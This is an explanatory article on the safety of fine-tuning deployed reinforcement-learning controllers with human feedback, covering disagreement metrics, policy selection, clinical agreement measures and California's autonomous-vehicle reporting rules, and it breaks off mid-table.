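# Safety of Fine-Tuning Deployed Learned Controllers with Human Feedback

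## What it means to fine-tune a controller in use

A learned controller is a control system that makes decisions based on training data, rather than on rules written by an engineer as in older systems. Many are trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve decisions by scoring their results. Fine-tuning a controller in use means continuing to change it after it has started work, while people watch it and supply some of the data for each change. These changes can fix faults left by the original training, but they can also damage behaviour that was sound before, while the controller is, for example, directing traffic or dosing a patient.

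A city might have years of records from the traffic light at a busy junction: how many vehicles stood in each lane, which signal was showing, and how the queues changed afterwards. Engineers could train a program on those records and install it, while an operator in a control room watches the junction and can replace the program's signal with her own. Some cities already run something close to this. An AI system has controlled the lights at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district since June 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026); traffic police there used to watch the rush-hour trouble spots and adjust signals by hand. *Traffic-R1* (2026) claims that its signal controller, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, serves more than 55,000 drivers a day and has halved the operators' workload.

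### States, actions and returns

The state is the description of the situation that the controller receives at a given moment. At the junction, it consists of the queue in each incoming lane and the current phase. A phase is a set of movements that have a green light at the same time, such as west–east. The action is the phase to show next. The policy is the function that maps a state to an action, and the controller is the whole working system built around the policy, including safeguards.

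After each action comes a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. For a traffic light it might be minus the number of waiting vehicles. A good immediate reward can be a bad bargain, since a long green for the main road empties it now and fills the side street for the next ten minutes. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, which adds up the rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish, say a morning rush hour):

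$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The return is the sum of the rewards, with each later one counted a little less. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of −10, −6 and −2, the return is −10 − 5.4 − 1.62 = −17.02.

Nobody knows the return at the moment of acting, so most methods learn an estimate of it. This estimate is the critic, written Q(s, a): the long-term return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The usual way to train a critic is to shrink its Bellman error:

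$$\delta = Q(s,a) - \Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\Big]$$

Here s′ is the state that came next. The error is the critic's estimate for an action minus the sum of the reward that followed and the discounted estimate for the best action in s′. This error averages zero for a correct critic. Suppose the estimate for holding the main-road green is −40, the recorded reward was −10, and the best estimate in the next state is −25. The reward plus the discounted estimate is −10 + 0.9 × (−25) = −32.5, so the error is −7.5 and training nudges the estimate of −40 upwards. Training the critic means reducing the sum of the squared errors over all the recorded steps. The simplest policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. A robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands, too many to compare one by one, so a second network learns to output the action directly.

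### From recorded traffic to real traffic

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on a fixed set of past interactions, without letting it try actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) contrasts this with online reinforcement learning, in which the learner acts and observes the results. Offline training is attractive for traffic lights because trial and error at a junction causes real traffic jams. *OffLight* (2024) starts from this argument and presents a method for training networks of traffic lights from historical data. The approach also suits buses. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses only past bus trajectories to train a policy that decides how long to hold buses at stops, and uses a simulator only to assess it.

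The weakness is the maximum in the Bellman error, which is taken over every action, including actions that the records never show in that state. If the old controller always gave the side street its green within 90 seconds, no record shows what happens after a 200-second wait, but the critic still estimates its value. Some of these estimates will be too high, and taking the maximum selects for them. An online learner would make the side street wait 200 seconds, observe the queue growing, and correct the estimate. An offline learner gets no correction until its policy is running the junction. By then, its actions have led to queues unlike any in the records, where the estimates are even less accurate.

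Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes catastrophic failures of naively trained offline policies to this shift. Copying the old controller's actions avoids most of the problem, but the copy often cannot outperform the original. Most offline methods therefore look for improvements while penalising actions that stray far from the data.

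For the same reason, good results on recorded data are weak evidence that a new policy will work well in use. Engineers usually test machine learning models on held-back data, but held-back traffic records show what followed the old controller's actions, and the new policy takes different ones. Statistical methods called off-policy evaluation estimate a policy's performance from another policy's data, but according to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are affected by the same shift and are generally too unreliable to settle which policy to deploy. It also warns that an offline-trained policy can perform arbitrarily poorly in the real environment.

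### Why change a policy after release

Poor coverage in the existing data is one reason to keep training after deployment. Records from a real road network also mix the behavior of several past controllers, a problem that *OffLight* aims to address. A few weeks of operation provide data on the consequences of the new policy's own actions, which the earlier records lack.

The conditions a controller works in also change. A new housing estate or a closed bridge alters the demand at a junction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that researchers have done too little testing under varying demand before field use. In simulation, its own controller cut average delay by 11–32% across movements compared with an optimised conventional system. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives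 a clearer example from health care, a phone-based programme called HeartSteps that prompts people to be active. Its first deployment served sedentary adults in the American Midwest, later deployments served adults with hypertension in the Northwest, and the fourth served adults with obesity in the Southwest, so what worked for one group was only a starting point for the next.

Some preferences cannot be recorded in advance. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a household robot that arrives fully trained but still has to learn where its new owners keep things and which of its habits annoy them. A traffic operator may likewise care about pedestrians outside a school, but the reward only penalizes queue length and leaves them out.

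Online fine-tuning changes a controller's parameters, so a traffic light may respond differently to the same queue tomorrow. A light that lengthens its green because the queue has grown is still applying the same policy, only to a new state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make this distinction for robots, noting that new observations can change the next action without changing the model's parameters. After fine-tuning, tests of the earlier version no longer fully apply, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* notes that the policy can perform worse than before.

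### What each kind of feedback tells the learner

An override provides more information than any other single act of feedback. When the operator gives the side street a green light, she identifies the state in which the policy went wrong and supplies an action she thinks is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes two ways to learn from an override. The learner can treat the intervention itself as a sign that the preceding behaviour was bad, or it can learn from the action the person took instead. What would have happened without the override can only be estimated, so the operator cannot be sure whether the queue might have cleared in another ten seconds.

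A stop halts the controller without showing what it should do instead. If the operator puts the junction on flashing amber, the learner can infer little more than that she preferred a halt to whatever was coming. The survey therefore classes emergency stops as a supplement, insufficient by themselves for learning what people want. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) formalizes the difference between stops and demonstrations in terms of the options a person chooses from. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses among all the actions in every state along the way, whereas someone who stops a robot chooses one moment on its planned path. That model assumes the person can see the planned path, but a traffic operator usually sees only the current signal.

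Ratings and pairwise preferences affect only later versions of the policy, so they do not help the drivers at the junction that morning. To give a rating, the supervisor scores a recorded stretch of behaviour. A score of two out of five for a whole rush hour does not show which of several hundred signal changes led to that score. The score also depends on what she has recently got used to, so she can give the same performance a four in the first week and a two in the tenth.

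Pairwise preferences, in which a person picks the better of two recordings, avoid that drift. According to the survey, people find this easier and answer more consistently. But each answer gives little information, and a learner with few answers may credit the wrong feature of the preferred recording. The recordings also have to be comparable. If one shows a wet Monday and the other a public holiday, the preference may reflect the traffic more than the policy.

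### How often the policy changes

The fastest schedule considered here updates the policy after each episode, so overrides made in the morning shape the policy used that evening. Both useful and mistaken corrections take effect within hours.

Periodic updating collects feedback over many episodes before each update. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), a system for robot arms, operators take over when an automatic trigger alerts them. The recorded takeovers are used to train a new version, and the cycle repeats. *Mulligan* (2026) uses a similar cycle, with an operator supervising every episode. On three real tasks, the human and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, although the early policies often failed when left alone. A weak policy can therefore do useful work while it improves, provided that someone competent is ready to take over throughout.

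A controller can also be trained continuously but updated on the robot only at intervals. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, trained a two-armed robot continuously while it inserted screwdriver bits and folded towels, but released a new version of its controller only after every five successful episodes. The robot switched versions only between episodes, so that a single version controlled each one.

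Under the third schedule, the policy is frozen during use. Gazi and colleagues cite a racing program that beat champion human players of the video game Gran Turismo with a fixed policy. Its designers had a highly realistic simulator to train it in, and the game stayed essentially the same from race to race. Without those conditions, designers can still collect feedback while a frozen policy is in use and train its successor on it.

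Gu and colleagues compared updating during work with this last arrangement. They kept the starting policy fixed while people supervised it for the same length of time, then trained it on the collected data with the same number of update steps. In 20 tests per task without human help, the two approaches tied on one task, while updating during work completed one more run on two others and two more on the fourth. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The clear benefit of updating during work was that the policy improved within the session, which took under an hour. A designer who doesn't need that speed can collect data first, then test the new version before anyone depends on it.

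### An early formal statement of the problem

*Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines these pieces in one framework, though robots had learned from human takeovers before. The framework starts with policies trained offline and adds a supervisor who watches them in use. Policy and supervisor together should achieve a high online score, which is the task return minus a penalty for disagreement with the supervisor. Li and colleagues tried to improve poor scores in two ways, by choosing among several candidate policies and by fine-tuning one of them after each episode on the overrides logged during it.

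Li and colleagues ran their tests on three simulated robots and a simulated traffic light. The robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, are standard exercises in learning to run, hop and walk. The traffic light was simulated in CityFlow, using traffic flows recorded in Hangzhou. For each task, they trained five candidates offline with conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that penalises high estimates for actions outside the data. The strength of that penalty varied across the candidates from zero to 100.

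A candidate policy's training recipe reveals little about how well it will perform. On Hopper, the policy trained with no penalty had a return of 39, compared with 3,450 for a penalty of 1. On HalfCheetah, the same two settings gave returns of 8,731 and 8,732. Li and colleagues measured these returns by running the policies, and they point out that offline training could not have supplied them.

The study used a program as its "human expert." For the robots, the program was a policy that an online learning algorithm had trained for a million steps. For the traffic light, it was a policy trained with double DQN, another online learning algorithm. Whenever the candidate's action differed from the program's by more than a set tolerance, the system executed and logged the program's action instead. No person could make that comparison at each of the 1,000 time steps in a robot's episode. In Gu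 and colleagues' experiment, human supervisors controlled the robot for 3.69% of the time steps on the screwdriver task.

The "recorded" data also came from the expert program. For the robots, it was the expert's training history. For the traffic light, Li and colleagues ran the expert with a random action mixed in one time in five and kept 500,000 samples, so the Hangzhou records supplied the vehicles but not the signal decisions. The candidates had therefore learned largely from the same program that later evaluated them, which probably makes agreement easier to reach than it would be with a human operator they had not learned from.

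Li and colleagues state that they considered only an expert and an environment that stay the same, which limits what their experiments can support. Of the reasons for changing a policy after release, they test only the repair of imperfect offline training. They do not test adaptation to changing traffic, because they kept the environment fixed, or to preferences that the reward leaves out, because the expert had itself learned from the task's reward.

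## Measuring disagreement between supervisor and controller

A controller can do its task well and still act in ways that its supervisor rejects. A traffic light might keep the average queue short by making one side street wait four minutes. Measures of disagreement compare what the policy does with what the supervisor does, or would have done, so that engineers can track the difference alongside the return. Some measures compare every action, while others only count takeovers, so the same week of operation can look good on one measure and bad on another.

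### Counting disagreements at every step

The disagreement count is the number of time steps in an episode at which the policy's action differs from the supervisor's. When the actions are discrete, like the phases of a traffic light, any difference counts:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_t) \neq \pi^{E}(s_t)\}$$

Here π(s_t) is the policy's action in the state at step t, and π^E(s_t) is the action the supervisor, or expert, would take there. The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A traffic light that chooses a phase every ten seconds makes 360 choices an hour. If the supervisor would have made the same choice 350 times, D is 10.

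A robot's motor commands vary continuously, and two such commands almost never match exactly, so this rule would count nearly every step. Li and colleagues therefore count a disagreement only when the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a tolerance τ:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi^{E}(s_t) \rVert^2 > \tau\}$$

The squared distance sums the squared differences across all the motors. Li and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.09, which corresponds to a distance of 0.3 on motors whose commands run from −1 to 1. HalfCheetah has six motors, so a step exceeds the threshold if one command is off by 0.31 or if all six are off by 0.13. Hopper has three motors, and all three commands can be off by 0.17 without exceeding it. The same threshold is therefore stricter for a robot with more motors. Li and colleagues use one value for all three robots and give no reason.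 A designer could choose a better value by measuring how far a command can deviate before the robot stumbles.

A full count of disagreements requires knowing which action the supervisor would choose at every step, including steps where nobody intervenes. Li and colleagues had this information because their expert was a program. A human operator who leaves the light alone may agree with it, may mildly prefer another phase, or may not be watching. Finding out would require her to operate a duplicate set of controls all day, or to go through recordings afterwards and mark what she would have done. If she spends five seconds on each decision, marking an hour of traffic takes half an hour.

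### Weighing disagreement against the task

The online score puts the return and the disagreement count into one number:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;-\; \alpha_2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\text{disagree at } t\}\Big]$$

𝔼 is the average over episodes, and the rewards here are not discounted. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the return and each disagreement count. For HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues chose α₁ = 1/8500 and α₂ = 1/1000. A good policy has a return of about 8,500 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its score is roughly 1 minus the share of steps in disagreement.

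Two of their HalfCheetah results show the weights at work. One choice of policy produced an average return of 8,682 with 554 disagreements, and another produced 8,308 with 72:

$$\frac{8682}{8500} - \frac{554}{1000} = 0.47 \qquad\qquad \frac{8308}{8500} - \frac{72}{1000} = 0.91$$

(The paper gives 0.46 for the first.) The policy with the lower return scores much higher, but the ranking would reverse if the penalty per disagreement, α₂, were much smaller. The returns differ by 374, which changes the score by 374/8500 = 0.044, and the disagreement counts differ by 482. The two scores are therefore equal when 482 α₂ = 0.044, or α₂ ≈ 1/11,000.

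The chosen weights count one disagreement as equal to 8.5 units of return. The ranking would reverse only if that value fell below about 0.78, so it survives a large change in the weights. But the experiment doesn't show that 8.5 is the right value, and Li and colleagues say only that they scaled the terms appropriately. At a real junction, somebody would have to decide how many minutes of delay to accept to avoid one objection from the operator.

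It can also be unclear from the score where an improvement came from. Fine-tuning raised the Hopper score from 0.70 to 0.88, but the return rose only from 3,368 to 3,374. Almost all the gain came from the disagreement count, which fell from 264 to 81. After fine-tuning, the robot hopped about as well as before and moved more like the expert.

The raw count of disagreements also favors policies that end episodes early. In another Hopper result, the candidate trained with no penalty was by far the worst of the five but had the fewest disagreements, 22, while the others had between 193 and 303. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over, so a policy that falls at once takes few steps in which disagreements can be counted. Dividing the count by the number of steps removes this advantage.

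Li and colleagues state weights of α₁ = 1/1000 and α₂ = 1/1800 for the traffic-light task, but their fine-tuning scores fit α₂ = 1/1000. The last three columns below do not appear in the paper and are recalculated from its printed returns and counts.

| | Return | Disagreements | Printed score | With α₂ = 1/1000 | With α₂ = 1/1800 | With α₂ = 1/2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 906 | 457 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
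| After fine-tuning | 928 | 147 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The paper's list of traffic-light candidates includes a policy with the same return of 906 and the same 457 disagreements, but gives it a score of 0.68. All five scores in that list fit a weight of 1/2000. Fine-tuning improves the score under every one of these weights, so the conclusion stands, but the size of the gain is wrong. The printed scores rise by 0.32, whereas the stated weight gives a rise of 0.19. Readers can find this error only because Li and colleagues printed the return and the disagreement count beside the combined score, and anyone who publishes such a score should do the same.

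### Measures that need fewer records

Most teams with human supervisors can record only what the supervisors do. Suppose a traffic operator supervises a traffic light that makes a decision every 10 seconds, or 2,880 decisions in her eight-hour shift. A crash blocks a lane, and she takes over for 20 minutes, or 120 decisions. Later she overrides a single decision to let an ambulance through. Her takeover count is 2, and her total takeover duration is 20 minutes and 10 seconds.

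Her intervention rate depends on whether the engineers count decisions or episodes. She intervened at 121 of 2,880 decisions, or 4.2%. If the engineers treat each hour as an episode, she intervened in two of eight, or 25%. The 3.69% that Gu and colleagues reported for their screwdriver task is a rate per time step, so it isn't comparable to another team's rate per episode. The average takeover duration also describes this shift poorly, because it is about ten minutes and neither takeover lasted close to that.

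Medical researchers often have to judge a policy that has never treated anyone, and they can do so by comparing its recommendations with what clinicians did in past cases. The concordance rate is the share of decisions at which the recommended treatment matches the one given. With discrete treatments, this is 1 − D/T, where D is the number of disagreements and T is the number of decisions. The comparison can be made at every step because a clinician acted at every step. However, the clinicians' decisions also determined which states the patients reached. A policy could match the clinicians in 95% of those states and, through its choices in the other 5%, take patients into conditions that the records hardly cover.

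| Measure | What it gives | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement count | Steps at which the actions differ by more than the tolerance | The policy's and the supervisor's action at every step |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps or episodes with an intervention | Start and end of each intervention, total steps or episodes |
| Takeover count | Number of separate takeovers | Start of each takeover, a rule for merging brief ones, hours or distance covered |
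| Takeover duration | Time under human control | Start and end of each takeover |
| Concordance rate | Share of decisions at which recommendation and treatment match | The recommendation and the treatment at every decision |

Concordance can be high for trivial reasons. If clinicians withhold a drug in 70% of cases, a policy that never gives it has a concordance of 70%. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

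$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses each option. For the policy that never gives the drug, both are 0.7 and kappa is zero.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) illustrate how fragile agreement is. They used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, their policy recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They sorted the doses of each into five levels, one for no treatment and four for the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave, giving 25 possible combinations.

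To simplify the patients' measurements, Gottesman and colleagues grouped them into 100 clusters and trained a policy on the clusters. They repeated this four times, each with a different random start for the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original in only 26% of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Two policies that agree in only 26% of cases cannot both match the clinicians in more than 63%, because they would then have to match each other in more than 26%. A team should therefore retrain its policy a few times and compare the resulting policies before drawing conclusions from how often they agree with clinicians or anyone else.

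Agreement on single decisions is also weak evidence of agreement over a whole course of treatment. The average stay in these records lasted 13 four-hour intervals. A policy that independently matched the clinicians 90% of the time would match them throughout such a stay only about one time in four, since 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25. Gottesman and colleagues found far less agreement than that, with an average of only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data having received the recommended treatment throughout. Those patients were not typical, since their stays averaged only 3.7 intervals.

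### What the counts leave out

Counting the steps where the two actions differ by more than the tolerance ignores how large each disagreement is. On HalfCheetah, the squared distance between two actions can be as large as 24, but a squared distance of 0.1 and one of 20 each add one to the count. With an insulin pump, one unit too many and thirty units too many would each count as one disagreement. Adding up the distances instead helps a little, though a small error in a dangerous state can still matter more than a large one elsewhere. Another option is to compare the critic's estimates of the long-term return of the two actions. But a policy's strangest actions are often rare in the data, and the critic is least reliable on rare actions.

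Many disagreements do not affect performance. If two roads have equally long queues, for example, it makes no difference which gets the green light first. Two HalfCheetah candidates earned almost equal returns on the task's own reward, although one disagreed with the expert 559 times an episode and the other 131 times. Their online scores were 0.47 and 0.90 respectively. Extra disagreements could matter for something outside the reward, such as wear on the joints, but not in this experiment, because the expert had learned from the same reward.

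The intervention rate misses errors that the operator doesn't notice. If a traffic light gives pedestrians four seconds to cross a wide road at three in the morning while the operator is watching another junction, the rate stays at zero. Comparing the policy's action with the operator's choice at every step would still miss mistakes that both make. For example, if no camera covers the cycle lane, both will turn traffic across it, and the comparison will show no disagreement.

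Supervisors may also step in late. Suppose short green lights let a queue build from 8:00, and the operator takes over at 8:20, when the queue blocks the next junction. The log contains one takeover, exactly as it would if she had acted at 8:05. It also links the takeover to the controller's decision at 8:20, which may have been reasonable, instead of to the short greens that started the queue 20 minutes earlier. Only someone who reviews the recording can add the delay between the fault and the takeover.

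A high success rate can depend on the supervisor's help, as it did with *Mulligan*'s early policies. The traffic-light results above probably have the same problem. The published figures are averages over the last ten rounds of fine-tuning. If the expert was still overriding the policy in those rounds, the return of 928 depends partly on 147 decisions that the expert made. The return of 906 before fine-tuning equals the figure from a separate evaluation of the candidates, so the comparison may be between an assisted policy and an unassisted one.

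Finally, the controller may have been right. An operator who sees an empty main road and a long green may switch to the side street, unaware that a sensor upstream has detected a group of buses. The count still includes this as a fault in the policy. People who take over in a hurry also make mistakes, and a system that logged every response as the correct action would record those mistakes as expert advice. In *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, a study of drivers, more than three-quarters accelerated and steered instead of braking after the car's technology failed, and a third of those later believed that they had braked. Half of all participants said that they had not seen the visual warning.

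### Agreement with clinicians and survival

Researchers have sometimes used disagreement between clinicians and a policy as evidence about outcomes. In what Gottesman and colleagues call the U-curve method, researchers subtract the dose each patient received from the dose the policy recommends, and plot mortality against the difference. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, the curve looks like a U. The researchers argue that the policy must be good because patients did best when their clinicians gave the dose it recommends.

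Gottesman and colleagues made such plots for their own sepsis policy. Both the fluid plot and the vasopressor plot had the expected U shape, with the lowest mortality at zero. They then added a policy that picks treatments at random and one that never treats anybody. These also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the three policies' curves were indistinguishable.

For example, the never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received is just the dose received. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the difference even if the drug does no harm. Statisticians call this confounding by severity, because how ill the patient is affects both the treatment and the outcome.

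Suppose that 5% of 1,000 mildly ill patients and 40% of 1,000 severely ill patients die, whether or not they get the drug. Clinicians give it to 100 of the mild patients and 900 of the severe ones. Among the 1,000 untreated patients, whose care agreed with the never-treat policy, 85 die (45 mild and 40 severe). Among the 1,000 treated patients, 365 die. Agreement with the policy therefore appears to cut mortality from 36.5% to 8.5%, even though following it makes no difference to survival.

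The random policy and the trained policy have similar curves because of how Gottesman and colleagues grouped the doses. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large. Each policy recommends the median of one of five dose levels, and all but the top level's median are close to zero on the scale of the plot. A policy's curve is therefore nearly the same as the never-treat curve unless the policy recommends the top level. Levels of equal width would avoid this, but almost all the patients would then fall into the lowest few, leaving hardly any severe cases to compare in each of the others.

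A regression can adjust for severity, which in effect compares patients who were equally ill. In the made-up example, this works perfectly if the records contain each patient's true severity, because mortality is then 5% among mild patients and 40% among severe ones, with or without the drug.

Real records only approximate severity. Suppose they misclassify one patient in five, regardless of treatment. Among patients recorded as mild, 5.9% of the untreated die, compared with 29.2% of the treated, because the treated group contains many severely ill people mislabeled as mild. Among those recorded as severe, the figures are 15.8% and 39.1%. The useless policy therefore still looks excellent after the analysis adjusts for recorded severity.

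Adjustment is also harder when treatment continues over several days. A severity score taken on the second day partly reflects the drugs given on the first. Leaving the score out brings back the confounding, while holding it constant removes part of the earlier treatment's effect. Ordinary regression cannot avoid both problems, and more elaborate causal methods still need records of everything that influenced both the clinicians' decisions and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the records are complete in this sense; that judgment requires someone who knows the disease.

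A regression therefore only partly answers the criticism, and a study that relies on one should repeat Gottesman and colleagues' test on the adjusted results. The adjustment has failed if random treatment or no treatment still comes out well. Even if both come out badly, the study has passed only a minimum check, because unrecorded factors could still make the trained policy look better than it is. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding such improvised measures and asking expert clinicians whether a policy's advice makes sense.

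Their own policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, which a clinician might catch. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm learned to prefer minimal treatment, which clinicians had rarely tried. An average over all patients can hide this kind of disagreement, but a breakdown by severity would reveal it.

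### California's disengagement reports

Starting in 2014, and for more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or another concern. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gives the last full year's figures and warns that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out vehicles in commercial service under deployment permits, so a company's most mature cars could drop out of its figures.

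*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, the circumstances in plain language, and whether the car or a person had initiated it. It also had to report the miles driven each month, so anyone could calculate the rate of disengagements per mile.

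The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules end disengagement reporting. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. The department accepted companies' argument that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, particularly during testing with a driver on board. It wanted data on performance problems that would not count a company's cautious safety practices against it. The DMV's earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* adds that companies objected to the work of reporting routine deactivations.

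The argument about caution is a good one, because a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will have more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, and may well be safer. The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the text of the rule was narrower. A driver who switched to manual control to pull into a depot had no failure or safety problem, so the text did not require a report. The difficulty was probably in deciding which takeovers safety had "required", which each company judged for itself.

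Instead of disengagements, companies must report what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, defines this as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The definition includes degraded or inhibited performance. When a test driver is on board, companies report a failure only if the driver took over in response to it. These reports are now monthly. Companies testing without a driver report immobilisations, in which a vehicle stops and needs help to move. The rules also cover collisions, miles travelled, police notices of traffic violations, and hard braking.

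The new rule's main weakness is that a learned policy can make a serious mistake without any malfunction. Suppose a car pulls out into a gap that is too small. Its sensors detected the oncoming traffic, its software ran normally, and its policy chose the action its training favoured. The test driver brakes in time. Under the old definition, the company had to report this because safe operation required her to take over. Now the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioned. A strict reading of "degraded" performance might include the case, but a company could classify the takeover as a precaution and leave it out.

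The braking reports may not fill that gap. They cover events in autonomous mode in which the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A test driver who brakes has probably left autonomous mode, so her braking would not count. The reports also exclude roads with speed limits below 35 miles per hour, including many streets near schools. The DMV set these thresholds to avoid counting harmless or sensible braking, and reasoned that unexpected braking is more dangerous at higher speeds. The reports therefore omit cars that should have braked and did not, and cars that swerved. Immobilisation reports have a similar bias, since they record cars that stopped when they should have driven on, but not the reverse.

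In other respects the new system covers more. According to the department's February proposal, companies would report system failures, immobilisations and mileage for vehicles in commercial service, which the old reports did not cover, as well as for those in testing. For test cars with a driver, though, California has replaced an imperfect record of human judgement with a record of technical faults. A policy that drives badly without a technical fault could therefore look better in the new record than in the old one.

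### Quantities to report together

A team that supervises a learned controller could publish the following for each version of its policy, measured over the same period and in comparable conditions:

- The return with the supervisor's help, and the return from separate tests without it. Episodes in which nobody happened to intervene are a poor substitute for such tests, because they tend to be the easy ones.
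- The number of takeovers per hour or per thousand decisions, with their total and median duration, and the number of hours or decisions behind the rate. These belong next to the return, since a robot that stands still gives nobody much reason to take over.
- The disagreement rate on a random sample of steps, with the tolerance. The supervisor should mark her own choice before she sees the policy's. If she disagrees at 10 of 200 sampled steps, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%.
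- A reviewer's judgement of each takeover and each sampled disagreement: how much harm the policy's action could have done, whether the supervisor acted late, and which of the two was right.
- Collisions, near misses, complaints and other harm that occurred without any takeover.
- All of these broken down by situation, such as rush hour and night, or mild and severe illness.
- If the team combines them into a single score, the weights, and the weight at which the ranking of the policies would change.

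## Choosing which offline-trained policy to deploy

Most of these quantities come from a controller already in use. Before deployment, the team has to pick a policy, and offline training usually produces many candidates. They can differ in training algorithm, settings, length of training, and random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) had up to 256 candidates for a single simulated robot task. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues found that changing only the seed could greatly alter the result.

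### Why a validation set does not rank the candidates

Held-back traffic records don't contain a new policy's return, unlike held-back photographs, whose labels reveal an image classifier's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that finding the policy's return usually requires running it, which offline training rules out.

An engineer might test the critics instead, and keep the one with the smallest squared Bellman error on held-back records. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why this can select the wrong critic. For a fixed policy π, the average squared error has two parts:

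$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s,a]\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s')) \mid s,a\big)\Big]$$

The first part measures how wrong the critic is. The second measures how much its estimates vary with chance events after the action, and this variation can shrink because the critic gives similar values to good and bad outcomes.

Suppose a green light gives an immediate reward of −10. The exit road is then clear or blocked with equal probability, and the final reward is −10 if it is clear and −30 if it is blocked. With γ = 0.9, the correct estimate for the green light is −10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −28. A critic that estimates all three values correctly still has an error of −9 when the exit is clear and +9 when it is blocked, so its squared error is 81 in every episode.

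Another critic also assigns −28 to the green light but values the two outcomes at −15 and −25. Its errors are ±4.5 at the first step and ±5 at the second, and their squares add up to 20.25 + 25 = 45.25. This critic does better on the validation test, although it is wrong about both outcomes.

### Importance sampling

The oldest method of off-policy evaluation, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

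$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\mu(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right) G_i$$

Here N is the number of recorded episodes and G_i is the return of episode i. The fraction is the probability that the new policy π would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old controller μ took it. If the new policy was twice as likely as the old controller to take an action, the episode's weight doubles. The weights correct the average exactly if the probabilities are right and the old controller sometimes took each action the new policy would take.

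The trouble comes from multiplying the fractions. Suppose an old controller chose between two phases by tossing a coin, and each episode contains ten decisions. The new policy always makes a definite choice. A recorded episode matches all ten choices with probability 1/1,024, in which case its weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Every other episode has a weight of zero. Suppose also that 900 vehicles get through in every episode, whatever the lights do, so that the correct answer is 900. With 1,000 recorded episodes, the possible estimates are:

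| Matching episodes | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
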